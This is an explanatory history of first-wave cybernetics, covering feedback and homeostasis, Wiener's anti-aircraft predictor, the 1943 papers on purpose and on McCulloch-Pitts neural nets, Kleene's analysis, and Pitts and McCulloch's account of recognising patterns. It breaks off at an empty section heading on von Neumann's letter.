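# First-wave cybernetics and its attempt to build a brain in hardware

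## What cybernetics set out to build, and the ideas it started from

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It took shape in the 1940s among mathematicians, physiologists, psychiatrists and engineers who believed that an engine keeps a steady speed and a body keeps a steady temperature by the same principle, and that one theory could cover both. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, dated the name to the summer of 1947 and derived it from the Greek for a steersman. The name "cybernetics" also honours the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that regulate engines, because "governor" comes from the same Greek root by way of Latin.

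Several of these people meant to build a brain, or at least a small machine that worked as a brain does. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) started from two findings that some scientists thought incompatible. Physiologists had shown that the brain resembles a machine, since it depends on chemical reactions and intact pathways, and psychologists had shown that animals behave purposefully and adapt to their surroundings. Ashby wanted to work out what sort of machine would fit both findings.

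The main figures were:

- Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worked during the war on predicting the flight of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns.
- Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School and Wiener's closest collaborator.
- Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist at the University of Illinois who studied the organisation of the cortex.
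- Walter Pitts, a young logician who worked with McCulloch on nerve cells as logical switches.
- W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, who built the homeostat, a machine that changes its own connections until it is stable.
- W. Grey Walter, who studied the electrical activity of the brain and built the "tortoises", small robots that responded to light and touch.

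The Americans met at conferences that the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored from 1946, and the British met at a dining club called the Ratio Club from 1949. Asaro writes in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that members of the Ratio Club, unlike participants in the Macy conferences, were interested in building working machines.

First-wave cybernetics lasted from roughly 1943 to the early 1960s. Its practitioners studied self-regulating systems from outside, as an engineer studies an engine. The homeostat and the tortoises belong to this period. Later, "second-order" cybernetics held that all knowledge requires an observer, and that a description of a system must therefore include the person describing it.

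### Feedback

A machine can act without sensing the result. Wiener's example, quoted in the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*, was a clockwork music box whose dancing figures follow a fixed pattern whatever happens around them. Engineers call this an open loop. In a closed loop, the system's actions change what it senses, which in turn changes its next action. A railway signalman who pulls a lever and assumes that the signal has moved is working in an open loop, and he may be wrong if, for example, snow has bent the signal arm. Railways close the loop with a telltale in the signal box that shows the arm's actual position.

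James Watt's steam governor is the standard mechanical example of feedback. The engine spins a pair of weights. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows, the weights drop and the valve opens again. Ashby drew this as a ring of three arrows, from engine speed to the distance between the weights, to the flow of steam, and back to speed. He also gave a procedure for finding the arrows in any machine without knowing its insides: hold all but two variables constant, change one of the two, and see whether the other responds. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) traces the idea of such a ring to a water clock of the second century BCE, in which a float opened and shut a valve to keep the flow constant.

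The governor works by negative feedback, in which a system measures the error between its state and its goal and acts to reduce it. A servomechanism is a powered device that uses negative feedback to follow a target. In a ship's steering engine, for example, the difference between the positions of the wheel and the tiller controls the steam valves, and the tiller's movement shuts them as it reaches the right angle. If something resists the tiller, the difference persists and the engine pushes harder.

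A thermostat with one connection reversed will turn up the heat when the room is warm. This is positive feedback, in which a change has effects that increase it further. Ashby used the engineers' term "runaway" for the result, and identified it with what other people call a vicious circle.

Negative feedback can fail too. Suppose a system starts with an error of 10 and, at each step, reduces the error by *k* times its current value. The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one.

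| *k* | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Shrinks smoothly |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Swings past the target and settles |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | Swings ever wider |
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | Runs away on one side (positive feedback) |

The error dies out only if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is 1, the error vanishes in one step, and when *k* is 2, it swings between 10 and −10 forever. When *k* is 2.5, every correction is in the right direction but too large, and it takes full effect before the next measurement. Engineers call such swinging "hunting". Wiener wrote that in a ship, delay combined with too abrupt a correction can make the rudder overshoot further each time until the steering breaks down.

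Wiener also gave the general formula for a continuous system. Let a motor multiply its input by *A*, and let a fraction λ of its output return for subtraction from the original signal *X*. The output is then

*A* / (1 + λ*A*) × *X*.

With λ = 1 and *A* = 100, the output is 0.990 of *X*. If the motor's strength is halved to 50, the output is still 0.980 of *X*, so with a strong feedback loop, a machine's load barely affects its output. But real motors lag, and if the signal at some frequency returns half a cycle late, subtracting it amounts to adding it. When λ*A* reaches −1, the formula's denominator is zero and the system can oscillate with no input.

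A single feedback loop may not be enough to keep a system stable. Suppose a ship's compass error sets the speed at which the rudder turns. The rudder keeps swinging as long as any error remains, so it is still turned hard to one side when the ship comes back on course. Wiener, drawing on the engineer L. A. MacColl, showed that no strength of feedback will stabilise this arrangement, but that a second loop will if it measures the rudder's angle and keeps it in proportion to the compass error. Wiener thought that the body needs the same layering, with the feedback that guides a reaching hand depending on other loops that hold posture.

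Positive feedback can also be useful. Anatomists had found nerve cells connected in rings. Ashby reasoned that if each trip around a ring weakens the activity, the activity dies away, and if each trip strengthens it, the activity climbs to a maximum and stays there. Such a ring has only two lasting states, so it acts as a switch.

The theory's greatest difficulty for anyone planning a mechanical brain was that stability belongs to the whole system, not to its individual parts. Two stable machines may become unstable when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable pair. A designer therefore cannot specify the "correct" properties of each part separately. For Ashby, the problem was to find what sort of machine could co-ordinate its own parts, as the brain apparently does.

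### Homeostasis

Cybernetics took its living examples from physiology. In the nineteenth century, Claude Bernard argued that higher animals live freely because they keep their internal environment steady. Walter Cannon, a Harvard physiologist and Rosenblueth's senior colleague, named this steadiness homeostasis. StatPearls, a medical reference work, dates the word to 1926, but Cannon himself pointed to a 1929 paper.

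Ashby's first illustration was blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose, and appetite increases. If it rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose from the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys excrete it.

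Many of these loops run partly through the outside world. Sweating cools the body only if the air is not saturated with moisture. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope must search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. Ashby saw no sharp division between the two cases, so he could extend homeostasis from glands to behaviour. A kitten meeting its first fire may sniff at it or walk into it. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire dies down and backs away as it flares, which regulates its skin temperature. Ashby called such quantities essential variables, and defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps them within the limits that life requires. By this definition, adaptation is a form of stability, which an engineer can measure and build.

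Ashby saw that the definition could imply that the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He replied that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures, though he thought the criterion also covered much of human life, including houses, brakes and car springs.

Cannon wanted a special word because he thought these reactions were peculiar to living organisms, as he says in a sentence quoted by Citizendium. The cyberneticians kept the word but put thermostats in the same class as organisms. Bechtel and Bich argue that the concept lost some of its meaning in the process, because textbooks now equate homeostasis with negative feedback around a fixed setpoint. Animals raise their target temperature in fever, lower it in hibernation, and prepare for night and day before either arrives. Some physiologists doubt that any part of the brain compares body temperature with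 a stored target. The criticism fits Wiener better than Ashby. Wiener described the body's inner economy as an assembly of thermostats and governors, whereas Ashby's definition requires only that a variable stay within limits, and his account of blood sugar has several mechanisms acting on it at once.

### Information, and two kinds of hardware

A feedback loop carries information. "Information is information, not matter or energy," Wiener wrote. The governor's weights need very little power to control a large engine; their position matters because it indicates the engine's speed. Wiener distinguished power engineering, where the aim is to save energy, from communication engineering, where the aim is to reproduce a signal accurately. Nineteenth-century physiologists had treated the body as a heat engine, but Wiener thought the nervous system was more like a vacuum-tube amplifier, which is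 useful even though it wastes most of the energy it draws.

Wiener and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories independently measured information in units of a single decision between two equally probable alternatives. Picking out one of eight equally likely messages takes three decisions. A message carries no information if the receiver could know its content in advance.

Hardware can hold information in two ways. An analogue machine represents a quantity by another continuous quantity, such as a voltage or the angle of a shaft, and its accuracy is limited by how precisely it is built. A digital machine, which Wiener called "numerical", represents a quantity by a set of choices among distinct states. Wiener argued for the digital kind on grounds of cost. He assumed that the cost of a scale is proportional to the number of positions it must distinguish, minus one. Recording one of 1,024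 values then costs 1,023 units with a single scale, 62 with two scales of 32 positions each, and 10 with ten two-way switches. Nerve cells, which either fire or do not, looked to Wiener like such switches.

The best-known brain models of the first wave nevertheless worked largely with continuously varying currents. Wiener's argument is hard to rebut for calculation, but it is weaker for a machine whose task is to settle into balance with its surroundings, because a physical system may do this by physically settling, without calculating anything.

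### What it would mean to copy a brain

"Replicating the brain" can mean copying its behaviour, its principle of operation, or its structure. A machine that copies the brain's behaviour gives the same responses to the same inputs. In his 1961 preface, Wiener described networks that adjust themselves until they operate like an unknown "black box", although their internal structure may be very different. Copying the principle of operation means using the same kind of process to get the results. Copying the structure means reproducing the brain cell by cell and connection by connection.

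Ashby wrote that his aim was "simply to copy the living brain", including its failures, whereas the designer of a calculating machine wants a task done, usually better than a brain could do it, and does not mind how. A machine that adapts only after something has gone wrong is helpless against a danger that gives no warning. Animals have the same weakness, since they spit out bitter strychnine but swallow a tasteless poison. Ashby took such shared failures as evidence that his model was a true copy, but this evidence is fairly weak because machines of many designs would fail in the same places. His principle also required parts that hold one value and then jump to another, and he conceded that there was almost no direct evidence of these in living tissue.

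Ashby rejected the idea of a perfect model. *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (Asaro, 2006) quotes a later essay in which he observed that the truest model of a cat's brain is another cat's brain, which is useless as a model because it presents all the same difficulties. He listed four alternatives: a wax replica of the anatomy, a jelly that shakes like a brain when struck, a chemical soup that reacts to drugs as the brain does, and a computer programmed to give the cat's responses to sounds. Each copies some aspect of the brain and omits the rest, and which one is best depends on the question being asked.

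Ashby already had his equations when he built the homeostat, and Asaro concedes that the machine proved nothing that mathematics could not have shown on paper. But many people still held that no mechanism could behave purposefully, and one working machine was enough to refute them. Such a machine is an existence proof, which shows that a mechanism can produce the behaviour but leaves open whether the brain uses the same one. Ashby claimed more than this, since he set out to deduce what properties any adaptive nervous system must have, and no single machine could establish that. A machine was also more persuasive than an equation, and its builder could interfere with it and watch what happened. While the first digital computers were still under construction, experimenting in this way was often quicker than working through the mathematics.

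## Purpose as feedback and the neuron as logic, 1940–1943

The two founding papers of cybernetics appeared in 1943. One grew out of wartime work on gunnery and defined purpose as a kind of feedback. The other treated nerve cells as logical switches.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so a gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. In September 1940, with the German raids on Britain at their peak, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He spent the next two years on a "predictor", a device that would calculate an aircraft's future position from its recent track.

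The obvious forecasting method, working out the aircraft's speed from successive positions and extending the line, magnifies small errors. If two readings one second apart may each be 10 metres out, the estimated speed may be wrong by 20 metres per second, and a forecast 20 seconds ahead may miss by about 400 metres. Wiener and Julian Bigelow, the electrical engineer he hired for the project, first tried an electrical network that avoided calculating the speed directly. According to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering, the networks that followed smooth curves best oscillated violently when the track turned a corner. Wiener decided that no adjustment would fix this.

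Wiener and Bigelow turned to statistics. They measured how an aircraft's past positions correlated with its later ones, and looked for the forecast with the smallest average squared error. Suppose an aircraft's sideways deviation from its average course has a correlation of 0.8 with its deviation two seconds later. If the aircraft is now 100 metres to the left, the best forecast proportional to that reading is 80 metres to the left. The average squared error of such forecasts is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²) of the average squared error from always aiming at the average course. Wiener's full method weighted every earlier reading and allowed for noise in the tracking.

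To test the circuits, Wiener and Bigelow simulated the path of an aircraft under fire. A projector threw an irregularly moving white spot on a laboratory wall, and an operator steered a second, coloured spot after it. Bigelow, who was a pilot, made the control stick sluggish so that it felt like an aircraft's. The operator's track then went into the predictor. This description comes from KubeDojo's *The Cybernetics Movement*, an unsigned online history, which dates the apparatus to the summer of 1941. Mindell dates a similar experiment to after a tour of military sites that the two men made in late 1942.

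The predictor impressed visitors. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories operated it on 1 July 1942 and later recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". The National Defense Research Committee paid for the work, and Warren Weaver, who ran its fire-control section, wondered whether the predictor was a useful miracle or a useless one. It forecast only about two seconds ahead, and a shell fired at a high-flying bomber is in the air for much longer.

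Mindell lists several practical faults. The mathematics assumed a very long record of the target's past, but a gun crew could track an aircraft for only a few seconds before firing. Starting and stopping the record added noise. Minimising the squared error was also the wrong aim, because it counts a miss of 200 metres as a hundred times worse than a miss of 20, although both are useless because a shell must burst within about ten metres of the target to have any effect.

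The decisive test used two recorded flights. Wiener compared his method with two simpler ones by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, and KubeDojo gives the number of hits:

| Method | Flight 303 | Flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Bode's simple method | 6 | 35 |
| Bode's ten-second method | 22 | 55 |
| Wiener's statistical method | 23 | 49 |

Over both flights, Wiener's method scored 72 hits and Bode's ten-second method 77. Wiener thought two flights were too few and wanted to compare ten or a hundred, but the committee ended the project in January 1943, after it had cost just over $30,000. Bell Laboratories' M-9 gun-aiming computer, which entered service in 1944, assumed that a target kept a constant altitude. Bomber crews soon learned to avoid flying straight and level, but Germany's V-1 flying bomb had no crew to take evasive action. Between mid-July and the end of August 1944, guns with the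 M-9, a new radar and a new fuse shot down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of the attack.

The project's lasting result was a way of describing people. Wiener and Bigelow compared the pilot to a servomechanism because his aircraft cannot change course at once and he is always correcting for its lag. The gunner also makes corrections, turning his sights to reduce the gap between the cross-hairs and the aircraft. His fire makes the pilot swerve, and the swerve changes what the gunner must do next, so to predict either man's movements, an engineer has to treat both men and both machines as parts of one loop.

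Wiener was not the first to think of a human operator this way. Mindell quotes a letter of May 1941 in which the engineer Harold Hazen proposed studying "the human being as a servo". A year later, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed the stability of a tracking loop in which the eye and brain detect the error, the muscles amplify it, and a handwheel turns the telescope. Bigelow was discouraged after watching real operators. Their responses were too subtle, and too far from proportional to the error, for the statistical method to be practical in gunnery at that time.

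### "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology"

Wiener and Bigelow wrote up the general idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, set out to study any object, living or not, purely by its input and output. Input is any outside event that changes the object, and output is any change that the object produces in its surroundings. They left its internal structure out on purpose. They then divided behaviour in stages, keeping one branch each time:

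| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether an observer may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, a roulette wheel is not |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way | A snake strikes too fast for its eyes to correct the movement |
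| Predictive or not | Whether the object extrapolates the goal's path | A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba merely follows a source |
| Order of prediction | How many paths the object must foresee | Chasing a mouse is first-order, and throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order |

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock is designed for a purpose but has no goal in this sense, because its hands have no final condition to reach. They based the idea of purpose on voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, not which muscles to contract. They thought physiologists who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had learned so little about voluntary movement because the current activated the output pathways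 without activating a purpose.

Their main step was to redefine teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. Scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect. In their 1943 paper, they called behaviour "teleological" if negative feedback controlled it. The present margin of error guides such behaviour, so nothing has to act backwards in time, and a teleological machine can be fully deterministic. Rosenblueth and his co-authors wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, although their scheme includes purposeful behaviour without it. These claims are consistent if the signals from the goal may come before the movement, as when a snake sees a frog and then strikes without using its sight to correct the movement.

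The paper's physiological evidence was a tremor seen in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine with too little damping fails in a similar way, swinging ever wider around a moving target until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

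According to KubeDojo, Wiener and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made people overshoot and oscillate in this way, and he named the tremor at once. If so, the engineers had worked out what a faulty loop would do before they heard of the patients, which makes the match better evidence that reaching depends on feedback than a resemblance noticed afterwards would be. It is weaker evidence about the cerebellum, because too much delay or strength anywhere in a loop can cause the same oscillation.

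"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also considers building an animal. An engineer of 1943 who wanted a robot that behaved roughly like one would use metal parts, some insulating materials and many vacuum tubes. The robot could easily be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". Later engineers who understood proteins might copy a mammal's structure as well. The limit of what they might build would be a real cat, because "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", whether born or made in a laboratory. Ashby later used almost the same remark to argue that a perfect model is useless.

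The paper put machines and organisms in the same classes of behaviour but found "deep differences" in their hardware. Pickering's claim in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it "erased the difference between machines, animals, and, indeed, humans" is therefore true only of behaviour. Machines get their power from speed, while organisms get it from having many parts that work at once. A television receiver of the time built its picture by scanning about 20 million points a second, one after another, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working side by side. The fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second. Anyone who wanted to copy the brain's structure would therefore need a very large number of parts.

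### Taylor's objection

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* carried a three-part exchange on the paper: a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) argued that the paper's definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also objected that the paper left "correlation" undefined, since in ordinary speech any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated. Finally, he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

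Rosenblueth and Wiener clarified their position and complained that Taylor had never said what he meant by purpose, which they thought weakened his case. Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it affected his criticisms. He wrote that their reply had removed some difficulties but left the fundamental ones. His own account relied on the agent's beliefs and desires, with both words used broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him "believed" that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that the cybernetic idea was old, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had provisionally defined purpose by whether an action agrees with what the agent expects of it.

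The criticism about motionless objects is weak. Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves said that "behaviour" was too wide a term to be useful until they had subdivided it, and their subdivision excludes motionless objects as passive. The criticism of "purposeful" is sound. Their definition of that word depends on what an observer "may" interpret, and they called it "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". They excluded the clock because its movement does not "strive" towards a final condition, so they relied on the idea they were trying to define.

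Control by error survives much better, because an experimenter can test for it by moving the target or pushing the object off course, then checking whether the object supplies energy to correct the difference. A marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl does not count, since all its energy comes from the push. Even so, an error exists only in relation to a goal, and behaviour does not always reveal the goal. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees holds a room at 18, an observer who watches only the room will conclude that its goal is 18, while the owner will call it faulty. People also pursue things that do not exist, and these cannot send signals to guide the search. *The Things We Do*, a later book on behaviour, adds that nobody had yet explained how systems controlled by error represent a purpose or where the purpose comes from. The 1943 definition gave engineers a good account of goal-seeking,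 but it did not explain what people mean by intention.

### The neuron as a logical switch

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts started instead with individual nerve cells. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) made five assumptions about them. A neuron either fires or does not. It fires only if a fixed number of its incoming connections are active together. The only significant delay is at the synapse, the junction between two cells. An active inhibitory connection always prevents the neuron from firing. The wiring never changes.

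The logician Stephen Kleene restated the rule more plainly in a report for the RAND Corporation. In the version that Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, gives, time advances in equal steps of about half a millisecond, the same for every neuron. Let *E* be the number of excitatory connections that were active at the previous step, *I* the number of inhibitory ones, and *h* the neuron's threshold. The neuron fires at step *t* if and only if

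*E*(*t* − 1) ≥ *h* and *I*(*t* − 1) = 0.

With two inputs, P and Q, this gives the basic operations of logic:

| Connections | Threshold | The neuron fires if, one step earlier, |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q both excitatory | 1 | P or Q fired |
| P and Q both excitatory | 2 | P and Q both fired |
| P excitatory, Q inhibitory | 1 | P fired and Q did not |

McCulloch and Pitts showed how to use these pieces with an illusion of the skin. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold. Their net has two receptors, one for heat and one for cold, and four further neurons:

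- A *delay* neuron fires one step after the cold receptor.
- The *feel-cold* neuron has a threshold of 2 and takes its inputs from the delay neuron and the cold receptor, so it fires only if the cold has lasted two steps.
- A *cold-ended* neuron is excited by the delay neuron and inhibited by the cold receptor, so it fires if the cold was there and has gone.
- The *feel-heat* neuron has a threshold of 1 and fires after either the heat receptor or the cold-ended neuron.

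| Step | Cold for one step only | Cold held on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cold receptor fires | Cold receptor fires |
| 2 | Delay fires | Cold receptor and delay fire |
| 3 | Cold-ended fires | Cold receptor, delay and feel-cold fire |
| 4 | Feel-heat fires | Cold receptor, delay and feel-cold fire |

The net reproduces the illusion, and a reader can check every step. It also briefly signals heat when a long spell of cold ends, which McCulloch and Pitts did not describe as part of the illusion. They noted that other nets, with different assumptions about the receptors, would give the same illusion, so this net cannot show how the skin's nerves are connected.

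McCulloch and Pitts proved two main results about nets without loops. First, any such net's behaviour can be worked out as a logical expression about which inputs fired at which recent steps. Second, a net exists for every such expression, provided that the expression is false when no input has fired, since a neuron cannot start firing without input. Kleene calculated that two inputs over three steps can have 2⁶, or 64, different histories, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules for picking out some of them. Half of these rules exclude the history in which nothing fires, and for each of them Kleene could build a net whose output neuron fires two steps later if and only if the rule picks out the history that occurred.

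### Loops and memory

A net without loops forgets everything after a fixed number of steps. The simplest net that remembers, in Kleene's version, is one neuron with a threshold of 1 and two excitatory connections, one from an input and one from itself. It fires if the input fired one step earlier or if it fired itself:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
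| Memory neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After a single pulse, the neuron fires forever. Its firing shows that the input has fired at some time, but not when or how often, and only an inhibitory connection could stop it. With the same wiring but a threshold of 2, a neuron that is already firing at the start continues only as long as the input has fired at every step.

A net's behaviour also depends on its starting state. Kleene imagined robots for the "Tuvian Navy" that were to abandon ship if they smelled no rat for three hours and then saw land. When their makers switched them on in harbour, all of them went overboard three moments later, because a net that has just started up is in the same state as one that has smelled nothing for a long time.

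Loops also let McCulloch and Pitts represent learning in a net with fixed wiring. They argued that any net whose connections change can be replaced by a larger net with loops that behaves the same way, but warned that this equivalence was not "a factual explanation". They believed that real learning is a lasting change in the nerves, because it survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma.

It is harder to say what McCulloch and Pitts proved about loops in general. They gave a sufficient condition: if a loop-free net can realise an expression, some net can also realise it with "at some past step", "at every past step" or "at every *n*th step" added. They also stated an exact condition for what nets with loops can do, but conceded that for lack of space they had presented the argument "very sketchily". Kleene found this part obscure and thought he had a counterexample to one of its formulas,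 a neuron whose firing depends on two other neurons having both fired at the start. He gave up on that part and worked out his own description of what finite nets can recognise, a class he called "regular events". In *Circularities in Nets and the Concept of Functional Matrices*, Moreno-Diaz and McCulloch say that McCulloch and Pitts had proved their theorems on loops "albeit obscurely".

McCulloch and Pitts claimed that a net of neurons can compute anything a Turing machine can, provided the net is supplied with a tape and the means to read and write on it. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes on an unlimited tape. McCulloch and Pitts introduced the claim with the words "it is easily shown" and gave no proof, but later accounts often credit the paper with proving it and leave out the tape. Without the tape, they said, a net with loops can compute some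 of the numbers that the machine can, but not all. This is because a finite net has a finite number of states. Ten neurons, for example, have 1,024 patterns of firing, so a net of ten cannot keep an exact count beyond 1,023.

The paper showed what follows if neurons obey the five assumptions, not that the brain is a digital computer. McCulloch and Pitts already thought that learning broke the fifth assumption. They did prove that some changes to the assumptions affect only timing; for example, inhibition may raise the threshold instead of blocking the cell. Kleene thought it implausible that any of these models fitted real nerves exactly. In all of them, neurons keep perfect time and never fail. He also pointed out that the body controls breathing mostly by the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which varies continuously.

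### Behaviour from outside, parts from inside

The two papers of 1943 agree about purpose. McCulloch and Pitts also called a system purposive if it responds to a difference in a way that reduces it, and gave homeostasis as an example. Rosenblueth and colleagues, however, ignored the inside of the object, so their description fits a torpedo and a cat equally well and doesn't show how to build either. McCulloch and Pitts specified every part and proved that an unlimited number of different nets can produce the same behaviour, so watching an animal, however long, cannot reveal its wiring.

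Someone who wanted to build a brain had a practical choice between starting from feedback and starting from logical neurons. With feedback, the builder could use magnets, motors or valves, as long as the machine reduced its errors, and did not need to know in advance every movement it would make. Nets of logical neurons made the machine exactly predictable, but the builder first had to write down what it should do in every case. Kleene described using such nets in "robotology" to make a robot "behave in a pre-assigned manner".

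## The brain as an information-handling machine, 1946–1959

After the war, the theorists of feedback and of logical neurons worked in one group. McCulloch chaired ten Macy conferences between 1946 and 1953, where he, Wiener, Pitts and the mathematician John von Neumann discussed the brain with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, McCulloch and Pitts's talk for a New York conference in October 1946, set out much of the view that Wiener's *Cybernetics* made famous two years later.

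### Signals, loops and memory

McCulloch and Pitts, like Wiener, thought that information, not energy, mattered in a feedback loop. They compared a nerve cell to a repeater on a telegraph line. The cell supplies the energy for its own pulse, so all that matters about an incoming pulse is whether and when it arrives.

One of the two kinds of memory they described was "active" memory, in which pulses keep circulating in a closed ring of neurons. Their evidence came from the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had traced such rings and used them to explain why the eyes go on flicking from side to side long after the stimulus has stopped. Wiener compared this with early computers that stored numbers as pulses running round a circuit.

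"Passive" memory is a change in structure. Suppose food makes cell 1 fire, which fires cell 2, which produces saliva. A bell excites cell 3, whose connection to cell 2 is too weak to fire it. McCulloch and Pitts proposed that if cell 3 is repeatedly active while cell 1 is firing cell 2, the weak connection grows until the bell alone produces saliva. They also suggested why an animal keeps behaviour that worked, though McCulloch saw no way to prove it. In their account, a problem drives activity through the net until some action solves it. The activity then stops, and the cells go on growing in the last pattern it imposed.

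Later neuroscientists kept much of this account. In 1971 Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander found cells in the monkey's prefrontal cortex that kept firing while the animal remembered where food was hidden, though researchers still dispute how much of short-term memory depends on continuous firing. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo showed that brief bursts of stimulation could strengthen connections in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours. Neuroscientists also kept the idea of feedback, but not in its simplest form. By 1961 Wiener thought the simple linear feedbacks of the early work were "far less simple and far less linear" than they had appeared.

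### Mental disorder as a fault in a loop

A feedback loop can start to oscillate if it becomes too strong or its timing changes. McCulloch and Pitts called this the "intrinsic disease" of negative feedback. They thought other disorders came from conflict between loops. An animal cannot swallow and inhale at once, so one circuit has to inhibit the other. A need suppressed in this way stays active and may drive behavior later, at a bad moment. They also reported that rats starved of both food and sex could prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. Three circuits can produce these circular preferences if each inhibits the next, but a single scale of value cannot.

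Wiener suggested that mental illnesses without visible brain damage are diseases of memory, in which circulating messages and altered synapses keep a harmful process going. A worry might spread until it occupied so many neurons that too few were left for ordinary thought. He compared sleep to clearing a faulty computer, shock treatment to shaking it, and brain surgery to disconnecting a part. He was scathing about lobotomy.

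Neurologists still attribute epileptic seizures and some of the abnormal rhythms of Parkinson's disease to activity in loops of neurons. Psychiatrists did not adopt Wiener's idea of circulating messages as a general theory of mental illness. It had little evidence behind it, since almost any treatment that disrupts the brain can be described as clearing a loop.

### Recognising a chord at any pitch

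The eye has a hundred million or more receptors. If each is either signalling or not, they can form at least 2 to the power of 100,000,000 patterns, but the brain has only about ten billion cells. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that the brain cannot keep a cell for every pattern and must somehow recognize a square at any size and the same chord in any key.

Pitts and McCulloch offered a method in *How We Know Universals* (1947). Let φ be a pattern of activity, *T* one of *N* transformations, such as a shift in pitch, and *f* a measurement that a net of neurons can make. The net applies every transformation to the pattern, makes the measurement each time, and averages the results:

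*a* = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*T*φ).

Transposing the chord first only reorders the terms in the sum, so the average is unchanged. This works if the transformations form a group, meaning that each can be undone and that applying any two in succession has the same effect as a single transformation in the set.

As an illustration, treat notes an octave apart as the same, which leaves twelve transpositions. A net shifts a chord through all twelve and records how often certain notes sound together:

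| Chord | C and E together | C, E and G together |
|---|---|---|
| C major | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| D major | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| C minor | 1/12 | 0 |

Neither measurement depends on the key, but only the second distinguishes major from minor. A net therefore needs several averages that together can tell apart the patterns that matter.

A net could make all the transformations of a pattern at once, with a separate copy of the circuit for each, or make them one after another with the same cells. Pitts and McCulloch thought the cortex did the latter. The auditory cortex lays out pitch along a strip, so transposing a chord moves its pattern sideways. They supposed that the incoming fibres rise at a slant, which shifts the pattern by a different amount at each level. They also supposed that a wave of background excitation sweeps up and down, and that only the level it has reached can pass the pattern on.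 The cells below then receive the chord as if it were sliding up and down in pitch. They identified the sweep with the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of about ten cycles a second, and proposed a similar scan through sizes for vision.

They also described a method that needs no averaging. A reflex through the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, turns the eyes until the centre of brightness is in the middle of the view. This negative feedback brings the object to a standard position before the brain analyses it.

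The mathematics is sound, but scanning becomes slow when transformations combine. Twenty horizontal positions, twenty vertical ones, ten sizes and ten rotations make 40,000 combinations. A neuron that fires at most a thousand times a second can handle about a hundred of them in one alpha cycle. Neuroscientists still debate whether perception proceeds in cycles, but they dropped the idea of a scan sweeping through the layers of the cortex.

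### Von Neumann's letter

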